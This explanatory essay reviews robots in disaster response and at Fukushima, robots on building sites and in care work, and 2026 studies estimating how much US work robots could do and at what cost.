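Robots have made the most progress in surveying. Much of the record comes from Robin Murphy, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University who had responded to 30 disasters by 2021. According to Uncrewed Systems Technology (2025), the Oklahoma City bombing and the Kobe earthquake, both in 1995, shaped her career. Her organisation, the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), flew the first small drone at a disaster after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. CRASAR lists at least nine disasters with flooding,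 including Katrina, where people used small drones between 2005 and 2015. In 2022 her team took drones and wireless communications equipment to Florida for the Hurricane Ian response (Texas A&M Engineering, *Texas A&M team helps with Hurricane Ian response efforts*, 2022).

By 2025 drones were so common that volunteers brought their own. Magill (2025), in *Drones Join the Front Lines in Deadly Texas Flood Response*, reports that volunteer drone operators helped search for victims after the July floods in Central Texas, which killed at least 136 people. Zheng, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *From Perishable Data to Disaster Preparedness*, later used drones to study the flooded area, where researchers had restricted access on the ground.

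A drone can fly a planned grid over a town by itself while a pilot watches, and software then joins the photographs into a map. Searching for a person takes more human control, because the pilot has to follow up possible sightings and somebody has to check the pictures. Drones can also interfere with relief work, as in January 2025, when a hobbyist's drone hit a plane that was fighting the Los Angeles fires and damaged its wing.

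Robots that go into rubble have made much slower progress. Searchers used some after an apartment block collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021. Murphy complained soon afterwards, in *An expert on search and rescue robots explains the technologies used*, that the technology was at about the same level as 20 years earlier. Ground robots typically cost $50,000 to $150,000, while a drone can cost as little as $1,000. Building collapses are so rare that companies have no commercial reason to develop robots for them.

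After the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, a team from Singapore searched the rubble for survivors using live cockroaches that carried infrared cameras and were steered with electrodes. The team found none. Rivière and Denain mention a more conventional machine, the $29,000 Elios 3, a drone that can bump into walls without crashing. It can inspect caves, mine shafts and the insides of boilers on its own, without satellite positioning. Because industrial customers also have a use for it, it has a better chance of being improved than a machine built only for rescues.

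People still clear most rubble with cranes and diggers, or by hand when survivors may be close. Remote-controlled diggers have existed for decades, and Japanese crews used them near the volcano Unzen in the 1990s. These diggers protect their operators but still need them, as did the remote-controlled machine that sprayed water inside Notre-Dame in Paris during the 2019 fire.

Freeing a trapped person takes medical judgement as well as strength. If a slab has pinned someone's leg for hours, lifting it can release substances from the crushed muscle that stop the heart, so medics may have to start treatment first. A robot that lifts the slab too early might kill the patient, however well it does the lifting.

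The easiest way to shut a valve after a disaster is to install one beforehand that closes automatically. Household gas meters in Japan cut off the supply when they detect strong shaking, so nobody has to enter a damaged house to do it.

Faster surveys could greatly shorten disaster recovery. Murphy estimates that using robots to speed up an emergency response by one day can shorten the recovery by 1,000 days, according to NSF, the US agency that funds scientific research. She based this estimate on earlier studies of disasters, so it doesn't measure how much time robots have saved.

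### The DARPA Robotics Challenge of 2015

After the nuclear accident at Fukushima in 2011, DARPA, the US defence research agency, organised a competition for robots that could work in places built for people. At the finals in June 2015, each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks: drive a vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross debris or rough ground, and climb stairs.

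In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, the robots carried their own power, and DARPA degraded communications for much of the run to imitate a disaster. Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* reports that 19 of the 23 teams scored points and 10 got more than half the available points. Only three teams completed all eight tasks, according to The Robot Report. The winning team, from the South Korean university KAIST, took nearly 45 minutes and earned $2 million.

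People controlled much of what the robots did. WGBH's *At DARPA Challenge, Robots Slowly Move Toward Better Disaster Recovery* (2015) describes operators in a separate garage watching screens and pressing buttons to trigger each move. One team's robot took more than 40 minutes to drive down the track, open the door and turn the valve, and then it fell over. The operators realized it had fallen when they saw that its cameras were pointing at the sun.

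Falls were so frequent that videos of them became better known than the results. DARPA had at first said that fallen robots would have to get up by themselves, but in the finals a team could pick up its robot and take a ten-minute penalty. Only CHIMP, Carnegie Mellon University's robot, got up unaided. Its stable design was supposed to prevent falls, but it tipped over where the slope of the floor changed by two or three degrees, with its arms still stretched out from opening the door.

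Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' own explanations in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* They found no evidence that robots fell because they moved too fast. Rushing did affect the operators, and all of the top six teams had a major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. The robots also broke down often. Atkeson's team had an Atlas humanoid from Boston Dynamics that ran for at most a few days between failures, and its two forearms rarely worked at the same time.

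DARPA had already made the tasks much more closed than the ones it announced in 2012. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* compares the two lists and concludes that only opening the door stayed as hard as planned. Teams put their robots in the vehicle before the clock started, and nearly all the vehicles had modifications to help the robot drive or get out. There was no rubble between the vehicle and the door. The robots had one valve to turn instead of several to choose from, and four stairs to climb instead of a ladder. Instead of reconnecting a hose, they had to pull a switch or move a plug that magnets held in place.

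The teams closed the tasks further by practising on copies of the course, but this worked less well than they had hoped because even small differences at the real course opened the tasks again. KAIST had trouble because the drill bit at the finals was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Another team's robot misjudged the height of the ground by 4 centimetres and fell. Atkeson and colleagues reported that behaviours which had worked perfectly in their laboratory became erratic on a supposedly identical course.

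Atkeson and colleagues argued that a rescue robot is useless if people have to rescue it. Of the teams that tried every task, they thought only CHIMP's and their own would have been useful in a real disaster. They were judging their own team, but they also wrote that no robot in the competition could have coped with a site like Fukushima.

Robots that do poorly in a competition may still improve. In DARPA's first race for driverless cars in 2004, the best car covered seven and a half miles of a 150-mile desert course, but five cars finished the race the following year. Falling is also less of an obstacle now than in 2015. Rivière and Denain mention a humanoid that walked through snow at −47°C for several hours, and control software that adapts when a motor jams or a limb breaks. However, neither demonstration involved moving rubble.

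### Searching underground in 2021

DARPA's next competition for disaster robots, the Subterranean Challenge, dropped nearly all the tasks that involved handling objects. Teams sent robots into tunnels, caves and mock underground stations to find objects and report their locations. Eight teams brought physical robots to the final in a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky, in September 2021, and DARPA ran a separate competition in simulation.

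The organisers of the DARPA SubT Challenge final hid 40 objects in a course with narrow passages, rough ground and dense smoke. NCCR Robotics' *CERBERUS team wins the DARPA SubT Challenge Final Event* reports that the winning team, CERBERUS, relied mainly on four walking robots and correctly located 23 of the objects. The Australian team CSIRO Data61 also located 23 but sent its last report slightly later, and the third team found 18. CERBERUS won $2 million, according to DARPA (2021).

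The robots had to explore an unfamiliar layout, which made this a much more open test of movement than the 2015 finals. DARPA closed other parts of the problem by telling the teams in advance what types of object to look for, such as backpacks and mobile phones, and by not requiring the robots to touch them. Even then, the best teams missed 17 of the 40 objects.

In 2015 the robots handled objects on a course whose tasks their teams had practised, and in the 2021 underground final they found their way through an unknown course without handling anything. Neither competition required robots to find their way through unknown rubble and then move some of it, which is roughly what a rescue involves. Murphy's complaint about the lack of progress also dates from 2021. Researchers had clearly improved the robots since 2001, but fire departments had little reason or money to buy them.

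### Fuel debris at Fukushima Daiichi

The longest attempt to use robots after a disaster is at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Three reactors melted down after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, leaving about 880 tonnes of melted fuel and other radioactive debris inside. According to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026), robots had removed about 0.9 grams in two rounds by October 2026, which is roughly a billionth of the total.

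Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owns the Fukushima plant, first tried to remove nuclear fuel debris in 2024, using a device that looked like a fishing rod with a claw. It planned to take only 3 grams but had to suspend the work when a camera failed, according to Insurance Journal's *Tepco Removes Nuclear Fuel Debris From Fukushima Disaster Site* (2024).

The next machine is a 22-metre arm with 18 axes, which the Japanese nuclear research institute IRID (2026) had been working on since 2017. It weighs 4.6 tonnes and has to pass through an opening in the wall of Unit 2's containment vessel with only 10 to 20 millimetres to spare. TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation* (2026) explains how the company made this step more closed. Engineers tested the arm's programmed movements on full-size copies of the opening. Operators in a remote control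 room now run those programs while watching camera images and a virtual model of the surroundings. With the earlier device, workers had to adjust the position by hand on site.

The copies can't show how the accident damaged the inside of the vessel. Rails and cables block the way, so the arm first has to cut through them with high-pressure water and scan the area beyond. TEPCO gave priority to these two steps and expected them to take three to four months of a six-month programme.

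In July 2026, before the arm had entered the vessel, the brake on one of its joints wouldn't release, although the arm had passed its tests at another site. TEPCO concluded that the joint's motor needed replacing. The company had already replaced some of the cameras because the originals withstood less radiation than their maker specified. The new cameras meet their specification but can't survive the whole job, so a two-armed manipulator will replace them remotely. If a motor at the tip fails inside the vessel, TEPCO plans to cut off the tip and pull out the rest of the arm.

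The arm went in on 2 October 2026, and TEPCO expects to collect several grams of debris in 2027.

Unit 3 has been even harder to enter. According to TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit 3 PCV Internal Investigation* (2026), the only available opening was about 14 centimetres wide, too small for the devices that had worked in the other reactors. In March 2026 the company sent in tiny drones. Engineers used the pictures to reconstruct the inside in 3D and found a hole up to about 3 metres across in the bottom of the reactor vessel, according to the Chinese news report *日本福岛核事故反应堆压力容器底部存在约3米大洞* (Xinhua, 2026). TEPCO plans to start large-scale debris removal at Unit 3 in the 2037 financial year at the earliest. Clearing all 880 tonnes within 30 years would then mean removing about 80 kilograms a day.

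Intact fuel at the same plant has been far easier to move. By December 2014 TEPCO had removed 1,533 fuel assemblies from the storage pool in Unit 4's badly damaged building, and between April 2019 and February 2021 it removed all 566 from Unit 3's pool. World Nuclear News' *Fuel transfer work begins at Fukushima Daiichi unit 2* reports that the company expects to finish removing another 615 from Unit 2 in the 2028 financial year.

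Radiation around Unit 2's pool is high, so operators use remote-controlled cranes there. In *Fuel Removal at Fukushima Reactor Going Smoothly* (2026), a worker says that the crew practised repeatedly with dummy fuel assemblies of almost the same shape and weight as the real ones. They could do this because a factory had made the real assemblies to a standard design. Nobody can make a good dummy of the melted debris, because nobody knows its exact shape or how firmly it sticks to the floor.

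The comparison isn't perfect, because a crane can reach the pools from above, while the debris is behind thick walls and gives off more radiation. Intact assemblies can be hard to reach too. At Unit 1, 392 of them are still in a pool on the upper floors, and wreckage from a hydrogen explosion has to be cleared before they can be removed. *Fukushima nuke plant struggles to clear radioactive waste debris* (Suzuki, 2026) reports that a new crane should load this wreckage into containers, and that TEPCO will have to build more storage for it.

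Japan now hopes that AI can help with the debris. The Korean report *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입* (Kim, 2026), which relays the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, describes plans for a consortium of government, companies and universities to study AI-controlled robots for the Fukushima site. Japan's economy ministry intends to budget about 400 billion yen. The candidates include drones that inspect the buildings and arms that cut up pipes. Learned control seems more promising for pipes than for debris, since developers can practise on ordinary pipes anywhere.

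### Why disaster work stays open

Disasters make it hard to standardise the work and hard to build a robot that can cope without standardisation, for reasons that vary by task.

Nobody can prepare a site without knowing where the disaster will happen. The fuel assemblies and the Japanese gas meters are partial exceptions, because people had already standardised them, for other purposes or as a precaution, and they survived. Drone mapping is a more complete exception, because the air above a collapsed town has hardly changed and the drone can fly the same grid as before. The lack of preparation therefore matters most when a robot has to touch or travel through what the disaster has broken.

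Disasters are also too rare to supply much training data. If each of the 30 disasters that Murphy attended had yielded 100 hours of recordings, the total would be 3,000 hours, or 0.6% of what Generalist used to train GEN-1. Drones overcame this shortage because farmers, surveyors and film crews use them every day, and photographing a flood takes much the same skills as photographing a field. Ground robots might get similar practice at demolition sites, which have plenty of rubble but no trapped people. The lack of data will probably be the first obstacle to ease, since robot foundation models are getting better at applying what they learn to new settings.

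A disaster can cut off power and communications and make existing maps wrong. Robots in the underground competition made their own maps as they went, which is good evidence that they can manage without one. Power is a harder problem, because the best four-legged robots run for about two hours, according to Rivière and Denain, and a search can last for days. Teams can bring their own communications, as Murphy's did after Hurricane Ian, but a radio signal may not reach far into a heap of concrete and steel. Losing the signal affects teleoperated robots most, and nearly all the robots that rescuers use today are teleoperated.

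Rescue is also difficult because it can't be repeated. Physical Intelligence's robot could practise on the same T-shirt hundreds of times, but if a wall comes down on a survivor, a rescue robot can't start over. A mapping drone can fly again if its photographs are blurred, but not for long, because crews clean up. When Zheng and colleagues wanted to record how high the Texas floods had reached, the traces were already disappearing.

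A robot can make unlimited attempts in simulation, but the simulated rubble would have to behave like the real heap. The real heap's behaviour depends on how its pieces touch in places no camera can see.

Finally, a robot's mistake can kill someone. That risk alone doesn't rule out robots, since driverless taxis carry passengers every day even though any trip could kill someone. Delay can also kill a trapped person, so rescuers might reasonably accept a risk that a factory would refuse. There is much more reason for caution when a robot is moving a slab above a survivor than when it is inside a melted reactor, where people can't safely go and a mistake may only waste time and damage equipment.

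Fukushima helps show how much each reason matters. TEPCO has electricity, communications and a budget that no fire department could match, and it has had 15 years with nobody inside the reactors to rescue. It has still retrieved only 0.9 grams of debris. Unknown objects and the difficulty of reaching and recovering the equipment explain much of that, since TEPCO lacked neither power nor time. A robot might do better in a collapsed house, because ordinary rubble doesn't destroy electronics as radiation does, but it would have to work much faster.

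### Building sites, old buildings and care

Some everyday work stays open for some of the same reasons, though no disaster has happened.

| Reason | Building site | Repair in an old building | Nursing and home care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to prepare the site | Partly, because it changes as work proceeds | Yes | Less in hospitals, more in homes |
| Too few events to learn from | No, though few are recorded | No, but buildings differ greatly | No, but privacy limits recording |
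| No power, maps or communications | Sometimes | Plans are often missing or wrong | Rarely |
| Attempts can't be reset | Often | Often | Yes, when touching a person |
| Errors can kill | Yes | Yes, especially with gas or wiring | Yes |

Builders, unlike rescuers, work from a plan, but the site changes as they work, and many of the fixed points a robot might use to find its position don't exist yet. Sangrey and Warszawski made this point in the 1980s in *Constraints on the Development of Robots for Construction*, adding that much of what people contribute on a building site is making up for its lack of structure. They estimated that a construction robot lasting three to five years could be worth more than $250,000 to its user, so the main obstacle at the time was technical.

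According to Rivière and Denain, construction robots in early 2026 still mostly did single steps such as bricklaying, demolition or surveying. *A Taxonomy of Construction Task Activities for Robot Workers* (Sakib, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined 169 task descriptions from seven building trades and found that 137 involved physical movement. The researchers then labelled the actions in 30 instructional videos. Of the 643 labels, 278 were for moving or positioning something with the arm, which robots are fairly good at. Another 114 were for solving problems, such as working out where to drill or whether a roof was damaged. Instructional videos usually show jobs going to plan, so real work may involve more problem-solving. The researchers' robot followed a script to carry out four of the actions, including hammering a nail.

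Builders can turn much of their work into closed tasks by moving it indoors. A factory can make roof trusses, wall panels or whole bathrooms on a line where the parts arrive in the same position. Sangrey and Warszawski pointed out that blocks could be much larger if nobody had to lift them by hand. The builder still has to prepare the ground and join the pieces on site, and the pieces have to fit on a lorry.

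Repairs in old buildings are harder to turn into closed tasks. A plumber may open a wall and find lead pipe joined to copper, or a cable that isn't on any plan. Repairs are common enough to supply data, but the data would be less useful if every house has different hidden problems. Cutting into a wall is also hard to undo, and cutting through a gas pipe can be fatal. Replacing a whole unit, such as a pump, and repairing the old one in a workshop can close part of the job, but a technician still has to remove the old unit.

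Repairing old sewers is a promising exception. Contractors can pull a factory-made lining through a damaged pipe and harden it in place. The lining covers the openings where side pipes join, so an operator then steers a small robot along the pipe to cut them open again. The robot works only inside a round pipe, away from the old cables and foundations that may clutter the ground under the street.

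The hardest tasks in nursing and home care involve touching someone. A robot that helps a patient out of bed has to support a body that shifts and may suddenly give way, and it has to stop if something hurts. The patient may also change their mind halfway through. Hospitals have power, maps and staff nearby, so these tasks are open for different reasons than rescue work is. But dropping a patient, like collapsing a wall, can't be undone, so developers can't let a robot learn these tasks by trial and error on patients.

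Transport around the building is much easier to close. Rivière and Denain report that robots from the company Aethon find their way between hospital floors at under 3 km/h, and that self-driving wheelchairs carry passengers between floors at Narita Airport in Japan, possibly on fixed routes. Most such machines work in buildings already mapped for them. Hospitals can also send laundry and cooking to places that suit machines, and a pharmacy machine can pack each patient's pills in advance.

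Home care offers fewer of these savings because each client lives in a different home, and one visit may combine several small jobs. A factory can cook a client's lunch, and a robot may eventually carry it to the door. But a care worker bringing the lunch might also notice that the client hasn't got dressed, or that yesterday's lunch is still on the table.

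## How much work is exposed, and how much is worth automating

To estimate how much work robots could take over, researchers have to consider how many hours people spend on each task as well as whether a robot can do it. Very few people fold hotel towels for a living, for example, but millions drive, clean, build or look after someone. Two teams made such estimates for the whole US economy in autumn 2026. They broadly agreed about who is most exposed but disagreed sharply about repair workers. One team had rated what robots can do now, and the other had rated how closely the abilities each job requires match what robot makers are working on.

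### Rating 19,000 tasks

Anthropic's study, by Legate-Yang and Massenkoff, covers about 19,000 tasks in some 900 occupations. It gives each physical task one of four ratings, based on the surroundings in which robots can already do it.

| Rating | Where robots can do the task | Share of all working time | Share of physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nowhere | 12% | 26% |
| E1 | Only in a purpose-built setting, such as an assembly cell | 23% | 50% |
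| E2 | In structured workplaces that people also use, such as a warehouse | 10% | 22% |
| E3 | In unstructured surroundings, such as a street | 1% | 2% |

The other 54% of working time isn't physical. The last three rows add up to 34% of working time, or about three-quarters of physical work, and news reports mostly led with these two figures. But robots can do about two-thirds of this work (23/34) only if somebody builds the workplace around them. In the kinds of places where people already work, robots can do about 11% of all work, and nearly all of that is in tidy places like warehouses.

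An E1 task is closed in a purpose-built setting and open nearly everywhere else. It counts as exposed even if no employer has ever built such a setting, whereas coverage includes only the situations that arise in the workplace as it is. The difference matters little for a factory that rebuilds its lines every few years anyway, but a great deal for someone who cooks in other people's homes, because a robot that can chop onions in a purpose-built kitchen may be useless in a client's.

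Drivers and warehouse workers are among the most exposed, and nurses and general repair workers are among the least. Exposed workers are more likely to be men, and they tend to have less education and lower pay. Language models can do much of the work that robots can't, so about 80% of working time is exposed to one or the other. The remaining fifth either depends heavily on dealing with people or takes physical skills that robots lack. If language models can't do any of the E0 work, that work makes up more than half of the unexposed fifth.

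*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) provides a rough check on the physical share. It used one of Google's Gemini models to score 17,893 O\*NET tasks for a different purpose, and 43.9% failed its test for physical feasibility. That is close to 46%, but it is a share of tasks rather than hours, so the match may be partly luck. It also does not show which of those tasks a robot could do.

### Why construction ranks first in another study

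In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) rated abilities instead of tasks. They had a language model condense 78 papers, industry documents and standards into a list of 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping, moving over ground and sensing touch. O\*NET describes each occupation by 52 human abilities, such as manual dexterity and oral expression. A second language model then scored, from 0 to 4, how closely each robot capability relates to each human ability.

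That makes 832 pairs. The model scored each one 20 times, answering in turn as a robotics engineer, an occupational therapist, an industrial engineer and a workplace safety inspector. The researchers averaged the scores and divided the result by four. Handling small objects and finger dexterity got the maximum score of 1, while flying or swimming and speech clarity got 0.

Adding up an ability's scores across all 16 capabilities gives its total relatedness to robotics, Rₐ. An occupation's exposure is the average of these totals, with more weight on the abilities that matter most in the job and that it requires at a high level:

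raw exposure = Σ Rₐwₐ / Σ wₐ, where wₐ = (importance / 5) × (level / 7).

Importance and level are O\*NET's own ratings. The researchers then rescaled the results so that the average occupation scores 0 and one unit is one standard deviation.

Construction and mining scored 1.12, the highest of 22 groups of jobs. Pile-driver operators had the highest score of all 774 occupations, and people who sew by hand were in the top five. Installation and repair scored 0.92, not far below construction, even though Anthropic found that robots can do little general repair work.

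Construction can rank so high because the formula doesn't measure how well a robot performs or how orderly the site is. A builder needs strong arms, good balance and precise hands, all of which relate to things robot makers are working on. An unfinished floor that a robot couldn't handle doesn't lower the score.

Harder physical work can even raise a job's raw exposure. Suppose a job needs only two abilities, manual dexterity with a total relatedness of 6 and oral expression with 2. If their weights are 0.4 and 0.3, the job's raw exposure is about 4.3. If the job then requires much finer handwork, which raises the weight on dexterity to 0.64, its exposure rises to about 4.7, although the job would be harder for a 2026 robot. This may partly explain why hand sewing ranks so high, even though cloth is hard for robots to handle.

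Sartor and colleagues call their index an upper bound. It describes the work that robots could affect if robot control models learn to cope with new objects, tasks and places as their developers hope, and it leaves out today's hardware, costs and regulation. It could therefore be more useful than Anthropic's ratings for planning an apprenticeship scheme for the 2040s, but much less useful to an employer choosing equipment for next year.

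The two studies have similar findings on pay and education. In Sartor and colleagues' index, exposure falls from 0.85 among the occupations that require the least education to −1.22 among those that require the most. Exposure to language models follows nearly the opposite pattern, with a rank correlation of −0.93 across the 22 groups of jobs. Exposure to robotics also varies by place. About 24% of workers in Kentucky are in industries highly exposed to it, compared with 12% in New York State and 7% in Washington, D.C.

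The researchers also removed one capability at a time to see how much the ranking changed. Without physical collaboration with people, the average occupation moved by 2.5 percentile points. Without touch and force sensing, it moved by only 0.4, the least of any capability. But the index adds capabilities together as if each were useful by itself, so it can't represent a task that needs several at once. For example, a robot that sees a glass perfectly can still break it by gripping it badly. The small change in ranking therefore doesn't show that robots can do without a sense of touch.

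### Language models as raters

Both studies depend on the judgement of language models. *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* (Nakamura, 2026), a Japanese commentary on Anthropic's study, explains that the company used its own model, Claude, to analyse the tasks and estimate working time, robots' abilities and costs. In some cases the study inferred these abilities from examples of similar work.

Random mistakes matter little with so many tasks. In a simple average of 19,000 independent yes-or-no ratings, they would shift a share of 34% by less than one percentage point either way (1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66/19,000) ≈ 0.7%). But if the model consistently gives too many yes ratings, adding more ratings won't correct the error.

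There is some evidence that this happens. Sartor and colleagues compared their model's scores with a survey of people and found that the model could reproduce people's ranking but set the scores at the wrong level. They cite a study of language models as judges, by Lyu and Thompson (2026), that found the same. They therefore advise using their index only as a ranking. If Claude has the same weakness, its ranking of drivers as more exposed than nurses is more reliable than the estimate that robots can do 34% of all work.

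Vague task descriptions cause a different problem, because the rater has to imagine the details. In November 2026 Waymo's cars were carrying passengers on ordinary city streets and had just lost permission to drive on California's freeways. A single rating for "drive vehicles to transport passengers" could not reflect both facts. It helps to split tasks, as Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga did with heating repair, but somebody would have to split thousands of descriptions by working conditions, and O\*NET has little information on those.

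What counts as being able to do a task also matters. Anthropic's ratings are based on what robots have demonstrated, and a robot can demonstrate a task long before it can do it reliably for a whole shift. Epoch AI's review, by Rivière and Denain, also considered reliability, speed and cost, and found that robots were in full commercial use for only two of its 14 tasks.

Fourteen hand-picked tasks can't represent an economy, but roboticists could apply similar criteria to a random sample of Anthropic's tasks. A sample of 400 would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, small enough to show whether 34% is roughly right or far too high.

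### Earlier measures of exposure

The best-known estimate of this kind is from 2013. OODA Loop's *No, AI Robots Won’t Take All Our Jobs* reports that Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University put 47% of US employment at risk from new technologies. They asked machine-learning experts to label 70 occupations as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model on nine O\*NET ratings to estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. The 47% is the share of workers in occupations with a probability above 70%.

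Frey and Osborne treated physical openness as an obstacle to automation. Their nine ratings included finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped or awkward positions. But they gave each occupation a single probability, so a job could count as high-risk even if a machine couldn't do a good part of it. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn accounted for differences in tasks within each occupation and estimated that 9% of jobs in the United States were high-risk. The two studies used largely the same expert judgements, so most of the difference between their estimates comes from whether they accounted for those differences in tasks.

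In 2019, Michael Webb measured exposure by comparing the wording of patents with the wording of job tasks. A patent for a machine that welds pipes raises the exposure score of jobs that involve welding pipes. This method avoids relying on anyone's opinion of what robots can do, but Sartor and colleagues point out that the patents reflect the robots of past decades, which were mostly programmed machines for repetitive factory work. Webb's scores may therefore be more accurate for the 1990s than for the 2030s. Other economists have used data on installed robots, which have a similar limitation because they show where robots are already used rather than where they could be used.

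Researchers have a poor record of using such scores to predict what will happen to jobs. For example, a prominent attempt to measure which jobs could move abroad classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable, but most of them still had healthy employment growth a decade later, according to Anthropic's earlier study of language models and the labour market.

The same study found no correlation between a measure of what language models could do in theory and the US government's forecasts of job growth. A measure that took account of actual use had a slight negative correlation, with forecast growth 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of exposure. Government forecasts are a weak test because they have improved little on simple extrapolation in the past, but the result is some reason to pay more attention to where employers are using robots than to where they could use them.

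### What a robot costs

An employer has little reason to buy a robot if a person does the same work for less. According to Anthropic, robots are cost-competitive for just 0.3% of job tasks, measured as a share of all working time. That is less than a hundredth of the work that robots can do.

The comparison is between yearly costs for the same amount of work. As Nakamura describes it, the robot's side includes the purchase and installation, and then maintenance, electricity and human supervision. Ignoring interest, we can write this as

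yearly cost = (purchase + installation) / years of use + maintenance + electricity + supervision.

If it takes two robots to match one person, the employer has to pay for both.

Packing is one of the few occupations where robots can compete on cost. Robots can do 97% of the work involved, according to *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news report on the study. Automating all of a welder's work would cost about five times as much as paying the welder, even though robots have welded car bodies for decades. A robot with cameras and AI can make the weld, but a human welder also moves large parts into place, climbs ladders and checks the finished joint.

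The car plant's welding arm avoids these costs because the frame comes to it. People who still weld mostly do jobs where the work can't be brought to a robot, such as repairing a ship or joining the beams of a building. The 0.3% covers only work that people still do. When a car maker bought welding arms, the hours people had spent on those welds dropped out of the statistics on working time. The calculation therefore leaves out some of the tasks where robots are cheapest, which helps explain why the figure is so close to zero even though factories profitably run 5 million robots.

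Installing a robot can cost more than the robot itself. Sanneman and colleagues emphasise these costs, as do Suzanne Berger and Benjamin Armstrong in *The Puzzle of the Missing Robots* (2022). Sartor and colleagues cite Berger and Armstrong for the point that the cost and time of putting a robot to work are major barriers compared with the price of the hardware. A company also needs people who can program and maintain the robot.

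In an invented example, a robot costs $150,000 to buy and another $250,000 to install and program. It lasts ten years and costs $20,000 a year to run, so the total is $60,000 a year. A worker who does the same job costs $50,000 a year. If the robot's price falls by 20%, the total falls by only $3,000 a year, and the worker is still cheaper. If installation, programming and running costs also fall by 20%, the total is $48,000 a year, and the robot becomes cheaper. A forecast based on robot prices alone could easily miss the effect of these other costs.

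People in the industry also disagree about what a robot costs per hour. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Chaddha and Minevich, 2026) argues that a market worth trillions of dollars depends on the answer. If a worker costs $25 an hour, a robot that costs $2 an hour breaks even at 8% of the worker's speed (2/25). Even a robot working at a tenth of the worker's speed would be worth having, as long as it needed no help. At $35 an hour, a robot would have to work 1.4 times as fast as the worker to break even, and few robots that handle objects are that fast.

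Sartor and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Svanberg and colleagues, which found that only a minority of the tasks exposed to computer vision would be cost-effective to automate at current costs. The gap between the tasks exposed and the tasks worth automating is much wider for robots, partly because an employer has to buy a machine for each place where the work happens.

### Forty years to reach 10%

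Anthropic estimates that if robot prices keep falling at their past rate, the cost-competitive share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Prices have fallen about 3% a year, according to 최. A further 20% fall, which would take about seven years at that rate, would raise the share from 0.3% to only 0.8%.

If its cost fell 3% a year for 40 years, a robot would cost about 30% of what it does today (0.97⁴⁰). If all the costs fall together, the estimate implies that robots now cost less than 3.4 times as much as people for about a tenth of all work. A fairly small error in Claude's estimates would therefore matter. If the true costs were 20% lower, the share of work worth automating now would be about 0.8% instead of 0.3%.

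The number of years depends heavily on how fast costs fall.

| Yearly fall in costs | Time until 20% cheaper (0.8% of work) | Time until 70% cheaper (about 10% of work) | Time until 80% cheaper (the welder's whole job) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7 years | 40 years | 53 years |
| 10% | 2 years | 11 years | 15 years |
| 20% | 1 year | 5 years | 7 years |

Nakamura notes that the study's projections hold wages and the content of jobs fixed. If wages rose by 1% a year relative to other prices, the 40 years would shrink to about 30. But wages could fall in jobs where robots start to compete with people, which would slow the robots' spread.

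Cheap humanoids could break the trend more abruptly. Home robots such as Neo and Isaac already sell for a small fraction of the price of Figure's humanoid. A general-purpose robot might also avoid most of the cost of integration if it could use the same tools and doorways as the worker and learn a job from a few demonstrations. But Sartor and colleagues write that humanoids have yet to show they can contribute to meaningful handling work. A robot that drops one item in ten would need so much supervision that its low price would hardly matter.

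Better software could have as large an effect even if hardware prices stay the same. If a new control model doubles a robot's speed, it halves the part of the cost that depends on robot time, as would about 23 years of 3% annual price falls. There is a lot of room for such gains, since most robots are still several times slower than people. AI can also make integration cheaper, as Claude's quick programming of a robot dog suggests.

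Still, Nakamura points out that software is easy to copy, whereas somebody has to build, install and maintain every robot. Even software spreads more slowly than its capabilities would suggest. Language models could in theory help with 94% of computer and mathematical work, but Anthropic's earlier study found that Claude was covering only 33% of those tasks. Sartor and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yu and colleagues, which found that just 11% of the large companies in the S&P 500 index have deeply integrated AI.

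The 40-year figure is a reasonable estimate if robotics carries on as before, but it is a poor forecast because the methods that control robots have changed so much in the past three years. The study also includes a scenario with faster progress. A buyer who wants early warning could watch the price of installed systems, including programming, and the number of robots one person can supervise. The price should fall and the number should rise well before the share of cost-competitive work reaches 10%.

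### Two per cent a year

Robots have also become more capable over time. Each year, they have become able to do about 2% of the physical work that they previously couldn't, according to Anthropic. The 2% applies to a shrinking remainder, so the work still out of reach after t years is

u₀ × 0.98ᵗ,

where u₀ is the amount at the start. After 50 years, about 36% of the original amount is left. Robots today can't do about 26% of physical work, so if the rate had been constant, they couldn't have done about 72% of it 50 years ago (0.26/0.36).

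At the same rate, the remaining E0 share would take another 34 years to halve, falling from 12% of working time to about 6% by 2060. In the first year, robots would take over only about a quarter of a percentage point of all work.

This looks very slow beside the recent progress in folding clothes, but the two may be compatible. Industrial machines could fold sheets decades before Sunday's robot folded T-shirts in unfamiliar homes. If a task counts as possible once a robot can do it in at least one setting, then a robot that folds linen in homes as well as in industrial laundries adds nothing to the 2%. This sort of progress may matter more from now on, because tasks that robots can do only in purpose-built or structured settings take up 33% of working time, nearly three times as much as tasks they can't do at all.

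A 50-year trend can also hide a recent acceleration, because a few years of fast progress at the end would barely change it. It is also hard to say when robots first became able to do a task, because companies publicise successful demonstrations and rarely publish failures. To check whether robotics is speeding up, researchers could rate the same tasks every year and report separately how many move from E1 to E2 and from E2 to E3.

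### Wages and employment

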